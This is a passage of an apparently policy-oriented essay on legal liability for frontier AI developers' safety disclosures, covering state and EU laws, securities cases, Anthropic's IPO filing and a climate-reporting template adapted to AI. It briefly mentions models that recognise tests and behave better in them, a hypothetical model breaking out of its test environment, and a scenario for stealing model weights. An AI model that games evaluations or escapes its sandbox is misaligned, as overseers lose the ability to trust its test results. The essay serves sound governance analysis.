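SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their safety frameworks. The law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. New York's RAISE Act has very similar rules. In the EU, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. That clause covers statements to the regulator, so it is less clear what would happen to a developer that misled the public.

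| Rule | State of mind | Most the defendant can pay | Who can bring a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11 | Irrelevant for the company; others can prove due diligence | The fall in value from the offering price | Buyers of the securities |
| Rule 10b-5 | Intent or recklessness in private lawsuits | Losses that the deception caused, in private lawsuits | Investors who traded; the SEC |
| SB 53 | Good faith and reasonableness are a defence | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general |
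| RAISE Act | Good faith and reasonableness are a defence | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | New York's attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

The state laws are stricter than Rule 10b-5 about state of mind, since a sincere but careless false statement can violate them. Their exception resembles the due diligence defence, though the company can use it too. But their penalties are much smaller. If a developer sold $10 billion of shares and a false test result in its registration statement caused the shares to lose 10% of their value, investors could recover up to $1 billion under Section 11. California could fine the developer $1 million for the same statement, or more if a court counted several violations. The maximum European fine would be €600 million for a developer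 with a turnover of €20 billion.

None of these clauses lets a person injured by a model sue over a false safety report, so that person would have to rely on ordinary law, such as negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already matter in such lawsuits, because American courts judge a company by what was reasonable and not only by what its industry usually does. It cites a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat owner at fault for not fitting a working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. A safety report could therefore help either party, by showing that the developer took recognised precautions or that it knew about a danger and released the model anyway.

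### Does liability produce candour?

Fear of lawsuits can make companies disclose bad news earlier, because waiting gives investors more time to buy at an inflated price, and those investors may sue later. Douglas Skinner (1994) found that companies gave advance warning of about 25% of large negative earnings surprises, compared with less than 10% of other earnings announcements. Joel Houston and colleagues (2019) studied three legal events that changed the risk of investor lawsuits. Companies published fewer earnings forecasts when the risk fell and more when it rose, especially forecasts of bad news.

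Other studies suggest instead that lawsuits discourage disclosure. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies provided less information after investors sued them over their disclosures. The lawsuits may have made these companies more cautious, though they may also have had less good news to share. Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang (2018) found that companies published more forecasts after state laws made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on the company's behalf. The type of lawsuit may explain part of the disagreement, since Houston and colleagues studied lawsuits that companies could avoid by disclosing bad news promptly.

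Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough safety documentation reduces the liability of responsible AI developers. They cite research on nuclear operators in which judges, lawyers and insurers gave weight to good records of governance. But a developer's lawyers may welcome a record of careful procedures and still want to delete a public admission that a safeguard failed.

Developers can also cut back their disclosures more easily than listed companies can. SB 53 doesn't specify how detailed their risk summaries must be, so a developer that feared large damages could replace a long system card with a few cautious pages and still comply. Higher penalties would work better if the law also listed the test results that every developer must publish, so that leaving one out would be a violation too. Under Section 11, companies already face this combination, because they have to fill in a prescribed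 document and are liable for what they leave out.

### A safe harbor for safety reports

Lawmakers could protect a developer's forecasts and admissions of weakness while keeping it fully liable for false test results. Congress passed a similar law in 1998 for the "Year 2000" problem, when companies feared that old computers would misread the date. The law barred plaintiffs in most civil cases from using a company's published statement about its readiness to prove the problems it described. To win a case over a false statement, a plaintiff needed clear and convincing evidence that the company had known it was false, intended to deceive or been reckless. The law did not cover securities filings. Companies published many such statements, but customers and regulators were already pressing them to do so, so the law's effect is hard to judge.

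An AI safe harbor should require both honest belief and specific warnings, whereas the 1995 act accepts either. Suppose a developer predicts that few people will get past its filters, gives its reasons, and turns out to be wrong. The safe harbor should protect it, because otherwise no developer will publish a useful estimate. But if the developer's own staff had already broken the filters in an afternoon, the safe harbor should not protect it, however many warnings accompany the prediction, though the 1995 act could.

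Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 31% of hacking tasks in one try, but leaves out a second test in which the model solved 70% in ten tries. Each published figure is accurate, but the report is a half-truth about test results and should get no protection. Writing that the developer "believes" the model scored 31% should not help either, because a score is a fact.

Admissions are the most difficult case. A developer might disclose that its model seemed to recognise some tests and behave better in them, so the results may understate the danger. If plaintiffs could quote this as proof of negligence, other developers would leave such admissions out of their reports. But admitting a danger should not excuse a developer for releasing the model. A workable rule would stop plaintiffs from using the admission itself as evidence but let them prove the same facts from test logs and witnesses.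 This would encourage candour only to a limited extent, because plaintiffs would still learn from the admission where to look, and lawyers might therefore advise against publishing it.

A safe harbor in a state AI law also wouldn't cover the largest claims, which are investor lawsuits under federal securities law. California and New York can't override that law. Congress would have to extend the protection to those lawsuits, or the SEC could provide part of it by using its power to exempt forward-looking statements.

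## AI-washing cases and the first listed frontier developers

The SEC's main cases about AI have concerned companies that claimed to have AI they didn't have, or whose AI hardly worked. Lawyers call this AI washing, after "greenwashing", in which a company understates its harm to the environment. None of these cases depended on whether an AI system was safe. But in 2026 two frontier developers became publicly traded, one of them as part of a larger company. Investors and the SEC can now challenge what these developers publish about the dangers of their AI, as well as what they report about revenue.

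### AI that didn't exist or didn't work

The first AI-washing cases came in March 2024, when two investment advisers agreed to pay a combined $400,000 (Gesmer Updegrove, *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures*, 2026). According to The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026), the SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, then brought three in August and September.

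| Case | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | Its AI used clients' spending and social media data to pick investments | It never used the data this way | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions, March 2024 | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | It couldn't support the claim | $175,000 |
| Presto Automation, January 2025 | Its voice system took drive-through orders without restaurant staff | Workers had to step in on the vast majority of orders | No fine |
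| Nate, April 2025 | Its app used AI to complete online purchases | Contractors made the purchases by hand | Fraud charges against the founder |
| GenesisAI, August 2026 | It ran a promising marketplace for AI models, with a customer waiting list | The marketplace was never viable and the list didn't exist | Former chief executive repays $50,000 plus interest and pays a $50,000 penalty |
| Cryptoaiml, September 2026 | Its AI trading signals were 98% accurate | It made no trades | Case pending |
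| TSAI Pro, September 2026 | Customers could rent AI trading bots for guaranteed profits | The bots didn't exist | Case pending |

Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it hadn't used its clients' data, but it kept claiming that it had. Presto was a listed company in financial trouble. It had cooperated with the investigation, so the SEC ordered it to stop misleading investors but didn't fine it. Nate was a private company whose founder, Albert Saniger, had raised more than $42 million. Investors lost nearly all of it when the company ran out of money. Federal prosecutors also charged Saniger, alleging that the app completed effectively none of its purchases by itself.

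Investigators can prove this kind of lie fairly easily. They can ask to see the trading bot, or count the orders that a person handled. It would be much harder to prove that a developer lied when it called a model's risk "very low", because there is no agreed measure of that risk.

### The SEC's attention turns to money

On 30 October 2026, after a week in which technology shares lost more than $1 trillion, the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was watching what companies disclose about AI. He wanted accurate disclosures "so that investors know what they're getting into", and said that where companies fall short, "enforcement will be present" (National Law Review, 2026).

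Law firms took this as a warning about the economics of AI. In Gesmer Updegrove's example, a large technology company invests $5 billion in an AI start-up, which spends much of the money on the large company's cloud services. The large company then reports revenue that came partly from its own investment. This can be legal, but investors need to know about it. Woodcock's published remarks don't mention safety. His division is also less active than it was under his predecessors. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's enforcement actions fell from 583 in the 2024 fiscal year to 348 in 2026, though its leaders say they don't measure success by the number of cases.

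Private lawsuits have become more common instead. Cornerstone Research, a consultancy, counted 7 securities class actions related to AI in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 12 in the first half of 2025. The Legal 500 reports that the number has risen every year and was still rising in 2026. Investors in these cases mostly complain about risk disclosures, claims about revenue and demand, disappointing results, and exaggerated accounts of what the technology can do.

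The SEC has shown little interest in special disclosure rules for AI. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee proposed that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose how their boards oversee its use, and report any material effects of AI on their operations and customers. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, replied that existing rules cover the material effects of any new technology, and that the agency should resist writing detailed requirements for each one. The proposal would not have required developers to publish the results of dangerous-capability tests.

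### Safe aircraft and stable dams

The SEC can punish a false claim about safety without special rules, as it has done in other industries under the general rules against misleading investors.

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. A month later Boeing issued a press release that pointed to possible errors by the pilots and the maintenance crew and called the plane "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Boeing didn't mention that its own safety reviewers had already identified MCAS as a safety issue, or that it was redesigning the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. The following month the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said publicly that there had been no gap in the MCAS certification process,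 although Boeing had by then found documents suggesting otherwise. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying them.

Vale, a Brazilian mining company, claimed in sustainability reports that it followed the strictest international practices and that auditors had certified all its dams as stable. In January 2019 its dam at Brumadinho collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had known for years that the dam was unsafe, had manipulated the safety audits and had removed auditors who were preventing its certification. Vale's American shares lost more than $4 billion after the collapse. Vale settled the SEC's case in 2023 for $55.9 million.

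Both companies made these claims outside their accounts as well. The SEC was able to act on a press release and a voluntary sustainability report, which suggests that it could act on a system card too. Both settlements also rested on a section of the Securities Act that covers careless misstatements in the sale of securities, so the SEC didn't have to prove intent. Only the government can use that section, and only if the company was selling securities at the time, as large companies often do by issuing bonds.

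These cases are less encouraging as a way of preventing harm. The SEC acted only after people had died and other investigators had established much of what went wrong, and it settled three to four years after the disasters. The cases also depended on specific facts that contradicted the claims. If Boeing had written only that safety was its highest priority, a court might well have dismissed the statement as puffery.

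### SpaceX and Anthropic go public

SpaceX acquired xAI, which develops the Grok models, on 2 February 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX listed on Nasdaq in June. Its filing describes xAI's dangers largely as regulatory and legal problems. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that SpaceX named the EU AI Act and the California and New York frontier laws as risks. SpaceX also warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's products, according to The Jerusalem Post. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reports that SpaceX also listed Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as a risk.

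Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October. Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November that the SEC had declared the registration effective and that it was selling 980 million shares at $83 each, a small part of them on behalf of existing shareholders. Trading began the next day, and the shares closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true if we exclude developers that are part of larger companies.

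### What Anthropic told investors about danger

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Many of the risks Anthropic lists are ordinary, such as losing key staff or running short of computing power, but it also warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse it or let it act too freely. It said AI-assisted research could move faster than the company can evaluate and safeguard its new models, and that a serious incident at any frontier developer could hurt Anthropic's business through public backlash and new rules.

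The warnings about particular failures are more useful. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a warning that models that help to build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect or fix. Anthropic also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports on a September draft in which Anthropic called models' possible awareness of its tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" and warned that it might discover some capabilities only after release.

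Anthropic included so many warnings partly for legal reasons. No safe harbor covers forecasts made in an initial public offering, so the legal protection for Anthropic's forecasts depends partly on how specific its warnings are. Its lawyers therefore had good reason to include every danger they could think of. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies such offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly list a sprawling set of risks.

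Anthropic avoided Alphabet's mistake of describing failures as only hypothetical after a real one had occurred. Its draft IPO filing cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of AI acting in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But Wang and Soni found no figure in the draft for spending on safety research. Earlier that month, Anthropic had said only that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing in one sample week.

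In the filing, Anthropic commits to much less than it warns about. thezvi reads it as promising to admit embedded evaluators but to slow down only if the whole industry does. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI for the benefit of humanity. But it told investors that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", as Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out. Its firmest commitment is about who controls the company. The seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* adds that the founders' share expires after a transition period if fewer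 than three of them remain.

Critics object to different things in the filing. The Los Angeles Times column objects that public shareholders could do nothing if the founders lost interest in safety. thezvi complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger to look like a normal company. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News by email that Anthropic's wanting money for more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety is a governance issue. The New Republic is most concerned about ordinary users, because Anthropic admits that the effects of regular use on mental health "are not yet fully understood" but relies on individuals to bring Claude into their workplaces.

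The New Republic also says in the company's defence that the trust is a real constraint that most rivals lack, and that Claude was one of two chatbots out of ten that consistently refused to help plan violent attacks in a March 2026 test. Brian Mulberry, an investment strategist quoted by Boston 25 News, considers the long list of risks a strength of American markets, because investors can see what they are buying.

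Investors learned something from the filing, but its warnings can't replace test results. A warning that models may recognise tests doesn't show how often the latest model did so, or how much its score changed. Those details belong in a system card, so it matters whether securities law applies to system cards.

### A false sentence in a system card

Rule 10b-5 may apply to system cards even though developers write them for researchers and customers, not investors. The nearest precedent involves Felbatol, an epilepsy drug that its maker, Carter-Wallace, had advertised in medical journals as safe. In 1994 the company announced that some patients had developed a deadly blood disease. The share price fell, and investors sued over the advertisements. An appeals court held in 1998 that the rule can cover an advertisement in a technical journal if market professionals use it to value the company.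 The investors still lost in 2000 because they hadn't shown that Carter-Wallace knew of the danger, or recklessly ignored it, when it published the advertisements.

A system card seems at least as likely to influence investors. Developers publish it with a new model, and Anthropic told investors that new models drive customers' use of its products and therefore its revenue. A dangerous result that should have delayed the release would matter to investors, if only because a delay could affect revenue.

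Suppose a listed developer reports that its model never broke out of its test environment in 200 runs, although the logs show that it did so six times. The shares trade at $100. Two months later a newspaper publishes the logs, and the price falls to $94. Suppose investors bought 500 million shares between the two dates and still hold them. If the whole fall came from the discovery, they could claim about $3 billion. The outcome would depend on the circumstances:

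- If a manager deleted the six runs to avoid delaying the release, investors would have a strong case.
- If an engineer left them out by accident, a private lawsuit under Rule 10b-5 would fail. The SEC could still bring a case like Boeing's if the developer had been selling securities on the strength of the card.
- If the testing team knew but the executives who approved the card didn't, the result might depend on the court. Judges disagree about when a company "knows" what only its junior staff know.
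- If the share price didn't move when the truth came out, investors would probably have no loss to recover. The SEC could still sue, because it doesn't have to show a loss.

The last case matters most for public safety, because some of the worst risks hardly affect the share price.

Investors would find it harder to challenge a false risk grade in a system card than a false count. Anthropic's prospectus may help it defend a grade of "very low". If investors already know that models may recognise tests, they can't easily complain that the card concealed this general weakness, though they could if Anthropic knew of a much worse problem with that particular model. The prospectus also doesn't contradict the grade, because its warnings about existential risk mainly concern future systems, while a system card covers one model.

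On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This promise sounds firmer than the filing as thezvi reads it, but investors could win a case over it only by showing that Amodei didn't mean it or knew of facts that made it misleading. The company also decides how much confidence is enough. A statement that Anthropic has followed its own procedures would be easier to test. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for risk reports and external reviews, and anyone with access to the records could check whether a required review had taken place.

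Section 11 covers a system card only if the company includes it in its registration statement, so it doesn't cover cards published after the offering. It does cover what Anthropic wrote about safety in the prospectus, for up to three years. Buyers could claim damages only if the shares fell below the $83 offering price, about 15% below their first-day close. Because 980 million shares were sold, each further dollar of decline could add as much as $980 million in damages.

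### OpenAI and the large groups

OpenAI is still unlisted, although Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls* reports that the company now expects to list in 2027. Rule 10b-5 applies to its private share sales too, as the charges against Nate's founder show. But private investors would generally have to prove that they relied on the false statement, and a fund investing billions usually negotiates its own access to information and contractual guarantees.

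Shareholders in OpenAI's business partners probably can't sue OpenAI over false statements it makes about itself. In 2022 an appeals court rejected a lawsuit against Frutarom by shareholders of International Flavors & Fragrances, which had bought Frutarom. The shareholders alleged that Frutarom had made false statements about itself, but the court held that buyers of one company's shares can't sue another company over what it said about its own business. By the same reasoning, someone who bought Microsoft shares after reading a false OpenAI system card would have no claim against OpenAI.

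Google DeepMind and xAI belong to listed groups, so false statements about their models can mislead shareholders in Alphabet and SpaceX. But whether a statement is material depends on the size of the whole company. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, and SpaceX also sells rocket launches and satellite internet. A false test result that would delay one model by a month could matter a great deal to Anthropic's investors and very little to Alphabet's. Investors must also sue the party that "made" the statement, which the Supreme Court defined in 2011 as the one with ultimate authority over it, so a parent has a further defence if its subsidiary controls its own model cards. If two developers published the same false statement about equally dangerous models, only the one that depends on AI for its revenue might therefore be liable to investors.

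## The TCFD climate reporting framework

Securities law can punish a false safety report, but it doesn't specify which subjects the report should cover. Companies could also choose what to cover when they first reported on climate change, and investors struggled to compare the results. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a coordinating body for the finance ministries, central banks and regulators of the largest economies, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) to write a common template. Michael Bloomberg, founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, chaired the task force.

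The template was voluntary and meant for investors, so it dealt with what climate change might do to a company's finances more than with the harm the company does to others. The FSB's *Recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures* (2017) has four headings, which contain eleven disclosures:

- Governance covers how the board oversees climate risks, and what part managers play in assessing and handling them.
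- Strategy covers the risks and opportunities the company expects in the short, medium and long term, their effect on its business and financial plans, and whether its strategy would hold up in different climate scenarios, including one with warming of 2°C or less.
- Risk management covers how the company identifies climate risks, how it manages them, and how this work fits into its management of other risks.
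- Metrics and targets covers the measures the company uses, its greenhouse gas emissions, and its targets and progress towards them.

A company can answer most of the questions on governance and risk management by describing its procedures. The questions on strategy and metrics are harder because the answers show how exposed the company is to climate risk.

### Scenario analysis

In scenario analysis, a company works out how it would fare in several possible futures, since nobody knows what the climate or carbon taxes will be like in 2050.

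An imaginary cement company makes a profit of $60 million and emits a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. It first picks two futures that differ in ways that matter to it. In one, governments keep warming below 2°C by charging $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide. In the other, they charge only $10, the world is heading for 3°C, and floods and heat do more damage to the company's plants. The company then estimates its yearly costs in each future. Finally, it tests a possible response, in this case installing cleaner kilns that cost $15 million a year and cut its emissions by 70%.

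| Yearly figures in 2050 | Below 2°C | Heading for 3°C |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon charge | $100 million | $10 million |
| Flood and heat damage | $5 million | $15 million |
| **Profit with the old kilns** | **–$45 million** | **$35 million** |
| Carbon charge with cleaner kilns | $30 million | $3 million |
| Cost of the kilns | $15 million | $15 million |
| Flood and heat damage | $5 million | $15 million |
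| **Profit with cleaner kilns** | **$10 million** | **$27 million** |

With the old kilns, the company does well if the world heads for 3°C but would eventually go bankrupt in the other scenario. The cleaner kilns cost it $8 million a year in the 3°C scenario but keep it profitable in both. An investor can learn this without knowing how likely either scenario is.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table assumes that the company can't raise its prices. If it could pass half the carbon charge on to customers, it would make $5 million in the below-2°C scenario even with the old kilns. A company that wants to look safe can choose such assumptions, so a report that gives only the conclusion is of little use.

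### What companies left out

Bloomberg called the task force's work "an unequivocal success" in the opening letter of its last status report, *2023 Status Report* (2023). By then, more than 4,800 organisations had declared their support for its recommendations, and 19 jurisdictions that together produce close to 60% of the world's output had adopted or proposed rules based on them.

Most companies' disclosures were incomplete. The task force used AI software to search the reports of 1,365 large companies for each of its eleven recommended disclosures. The average company made 3.2 of them for 2020 and 5.3 for 2022. The share that made at least five rose from 18% to 58%, but only 4% made all eleven. Companies most often reported the climate metrics they use (71%) and least often whether their strategy would hold up in different climate scenarios (11%). In an earlier survey of more than 200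 companies, nearly 90% had called the scenario disclosure difficult. The software checked whether the information appeared to be present but did not assess its quality.

Bingler, Kraus and Leippold measured how much companies wrote about climate risk under each of the TCFD's four headings. They trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to identify and sort the relevant sentences, then ran it on six years of annual reports from more than 800 companies that supported the TCFD. Climate disclosure rose by only about 1.9 percentage points between 2017 and 2020, mostly under governance and risk management. Outside energy and utilities, companies wrote very little about strategy or about metrics and targets, which investors need most. Their paper, *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (2022), concludes that companies' support for the TCFD was mostly cheap talk.

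This seems to conflict with the task force's finding that metrics were the most common disclosure. But Bingler and her co-authors measured the amount of text, so a table of emissions would count for much less than three pages about committees. They also looked only at annual reports, while the task force included the separate sustainability reports in which many companies put their figures. Their results show that declaring support for the template changed annual reports very little, but they don't prove that companies hid their metrics.

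A later study, *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024), found less cheap talk only at companies that investors had targeted for pressure over climate change. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), which reviews this research, adds that voluntary disclosure was often associated with more cheap talk, and that emissions grew faster at companies with more of it. These are correlations, but they suggest that a company's support for a voluntary template is weak evidence of its conduct.

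There is some evidence from France that mandatory reporting helps. France has required large financial institutions to report on climate risk since 2016, and Bingler and colleagues found that French companies disclosed much more than companies elsewhere, particularly about strategy and metrics. This evidence is weak because it comes from one country, and European companies tend to disclose more anyway. Saeri and colleagues cite a stronger study from Britain, where listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government required them to report emissions in their annual reports.

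### From template to law

In June 2023 the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) turned the TCFD's recommendations into a formal standard, IFRS S2. The ISSB is a private body under the same foundation as the international accounting board. According to the FSB's *Progress Report on Climate-Related Disclosures* (2023), the worldwide association of securities regulators endorsed the standard within a month and asked its 130 member jurisdictions to consider adopting it. In the first year, the ISSB let companies publish their climate report later than their accounts and leave out the emissions of their suppliers and customers. The FSB then disbanded the task force.

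IFRS S2 binds companies only where a government or regulator adopts it. By mid-2025, the IFRS Foundation counted 36 jurisdictions that had adopted or used the ISSB's standards or were close to doing so. Turkey made them compulsory for many companies from 2024, and Australia started with its largest companies in 2025. Japan is phasing in a version from the financial year ending in March 2027. Canada's securities regulators paused work on a compulsory rule in April 2025. The EU has its own standards, which also cover the harm companies do to others.

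The United States has moved away from requiring TCFD-style disclosure. In March 2024, after receiving more than 24,000 comments, the SEC adopted a climate rule that drew on the TCFD, with three Democrats voting for it and two Republicans against (AP, *SEC moves to repeal rule that requires companies to report greenhouse gas*, 2026). The required disclosures included material climate risks, the use of scenario analysis and, for larger companies, material emissions (Mondaq, *SEC Proposes To Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*). States and business groups sued at once, and the SEC suspended the rule in April 2024. A year later, under Republican leadership, it stopped defending the rule. The appeals court put the case on hold and told the SEC to either defend the rule or reconsider it properly.

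On 29 May 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the whole rule, calling it "a dramatic overreach" of its legal authority and bad policy. Comments closed on 3 August. The rule has never taken effect, and at the start of December the Climate Litigation Database's docket for *Iowa v. Securities & Exchange Commission* showed no ruling on the rule's legality.

The SEC argues that the rule would cost companies more than the information is worth to investors. Environmental groups reply that climate risk is financial risk. If the rule were rescinded, companies would still have to disclose climate risks that are material to their investors, but investors would lose the common format. National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate Disclosure Rules* (2026) expects investors to keep asking for comparable data and suggests that American companies use the ISSB's standards voluntarily. Using a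 common format would then be voluntary, roughly as it was in 2017.

An SEC rule on AI safety would face the same objection, since much of the danger falls on people who own no shares. The state AI laws avoid that objection because legislatures passed them.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

AI developers already have a voluntary reporting template. In 2023 the G7 countries, under Japan's presidency, agreed the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire on how developers follow the code. Its seven parts cover risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labelling of AI-generated content, safety research, and wider benefits to society.

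Twenty organisations answered in the first round, and the OECD published their reports that spring. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as Japanese telephone companies that face very different risks. The OECD's later analysis found that the organisations used many methods to identify and test for risks, and that it was mostly the larger technology companies that had tools for labelling AI-generated content.

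Unlike system cards, the reports put answers to the same questions in one place. But most of the questions ask an organisation to describe its practices in its own words. Two developers can say that they test for dangerous capabilities before release without giving any scores. Saeri and colleagues describe the framework as voluntary, self-attested and unverified. It therefore resembles the parts of the TCFD template that companies found easiest to fill in, and would do little to show which developer's models are more dangerous.

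### The four headings at a frontier developer

The TCFD template works quite well for AI if it covers risks to the public as well as to the company's finances. The table gives one AI version of each of the eleven disclosures.

| Heading | Disclosure | What a frontier developer would report |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Board oversight | Which directors see the results of dangerous-capability tests, how often, and whether they can stop a release |
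| | Management's role | Who decides on releases, and how often that person overruled safety staff in the past year |
| Strategy | Risks | The main dangers it expects from its models over one, three and ten years, including models it uses only internally |
| | Effect on plans | Releases it delayed, limited or cancelled for safety reasons, and the share of its computing power spent on safety |
| | Resilience | How its safeguards and security would perform in set scenarios |
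| Risk management | Identifying risks | How it chooses its tests, and who outside the company reviews the choice |
| | Managing risks | Which result triggers which safeguard |
| | Integration | How test results reach the people who plan training runs and set release dates |
| Metrics and targets | Metrics | Test scores, with the model version, number of attempts and tools allowed |
| | Emissions | Counts of actual failures, such as safeguards that users got around or internal models that exceeded their permissions |
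| | Targets | The thresholds it set last year, and whether its models stayed below them |

The emissions row is the weakest match. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever company emits it, but AI safeguard failures can range from trivial to disastrous. A developer that looks harder will also find more failures. Developers would therefore need to report failure counts alongside a description of each serious case and of how they searched.

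California's SB 53 covers much of governance and risk management by requiring developers to describe them in their safety frameworks. It requires much less on strategy and metrics. If developers behave like the companies in Bingler's sample, they will write much more about procedures than about results. To counter this, a law could prescribe the strategy and metrics items in detail and keep the descriptions of procedure short.

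### If someone stole the model

A regulator could give every developer the same scenario, which would stop them from choosing an easy one. Suppose the regulator asks what would happen if a foreign intelligence service broke into the developer's network and began to copy the weights of its most capable model. The thief could run the stolen model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer couldn't take it back.

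Suppose a thief tries to copy a model's weights, which take up 2 terabytes, and the developer limits the data leaving the servers that hold them to 10 megabytes a second. Copying everything would take about 56 hours. If the developer took five days to notice an intruder in its last drill, the thief would finish before being noticed. Cutting the limit to 1 megabyte a second would lengthen the theft to 23 days and give the developer time to stop it. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had begun to restrict outgoing data in this way. The limit wouldn't stop an employee who walked out with a disk, so the regulator should set a second scenario with an insider.

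The developer would have to report:

- how the model scores on dangerous-capability tests with its filters off and its refusals trained away, since the thief would have that version;
- how many people can copy the weights, and whether any of them can do so alone;
- how long the theft would take, and how quickly the developer noticed intruders in its most recent drills;
- whom it would warn after a theft, and how soon;
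- what the theft would cost the company, and what it would cost to prevent.

Some of these answers would help someone steal a model, so the regulator should get the full version and the public a summary. Insurers could also use the answers. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue that standard disclosures would let insurers, customers and investors reward safer developers, citing owners of commercial buildings who installed new roofs and made other improvements to keep their premiums down. But an insurer prices the losses it has agreed to cover, and most victims of a stolen model would probably not be parties to the policy.

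### Compelled speech

In the United States, a developer might refuse to write such a report on the ground that the First Amendment protects it from having to speak. The US Chamber of Commerce and others made this argument in January 2024, when they sued over two California climate laws that they said force companies to speak on a controversial subject. SB 261 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $500 million in revenue to publish a report based on the TCFD template every two years. SB 253 requires those with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions.

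How strictly courts review a disclosure law depends on the kind of speech it compels. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a state can make a business include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in its advertising, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Lower courts have applied this lenient test to other commercial disclosures. A law that makes a company give its opinion on a disputed question usually has to pass a much stricter test.

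A federal judge refused to suspend either climate law in August 2025. That November, an appeals court suspended SB 261 while it considered the case but left SB 253 in force. The court gave no reasons. The judges may have been more troubled by SB 261's required written disclosures about future risk than by SB 253's required emissions figures, but SB 261's closer deadline may also explain the difference. Dechert's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* described SB 261 as still paused in mid-2026.

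The same appeals court has decided cases that are closer to AI safety reports. In 2024 it blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful content, because it made them give opinions on a contested subject. Those assessments were confidential, so sending safety reports only to a regulator may not avoid the problem. Weeks later the court blocked a law that made social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and extremism. But in 2019 it let Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about federal radiation guidelines, because the notice was factual. Courts that cover New York and Illinois don't have to follow these rulings.

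A developer that challenged SB 53 on free-speech grounds would probably attack the duty to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, since experts disagree about how large that risk is. California could reply that the law prescribes no conclusion and only requires the developer to summarise its own assessment of its own product. The outcome is hard to predict. xAI has already shown that it is willing to bring such a challenge, making a free-speech argument in a 2025 lawsuit against a California law on disclosing training data.

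A duty to publish a test score, the model version or the number of failed safeguards would be much easier to defend in court, because these are facts about a product. A state that wanted developers to report on the theft scenario could ask for the data limit and the detection times from drills, and let the regulator work out whether the thief would escape. Asking the developer to declare how resilient it is would be legally riskier and would probably get a vaguer answer.

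## The Greenhouse Gas Protocol and the search for a common measure

The TCFD asked companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions but didn't have to invent a method for measuring them, because two non-governmental organisations had published one 16 years earlier.

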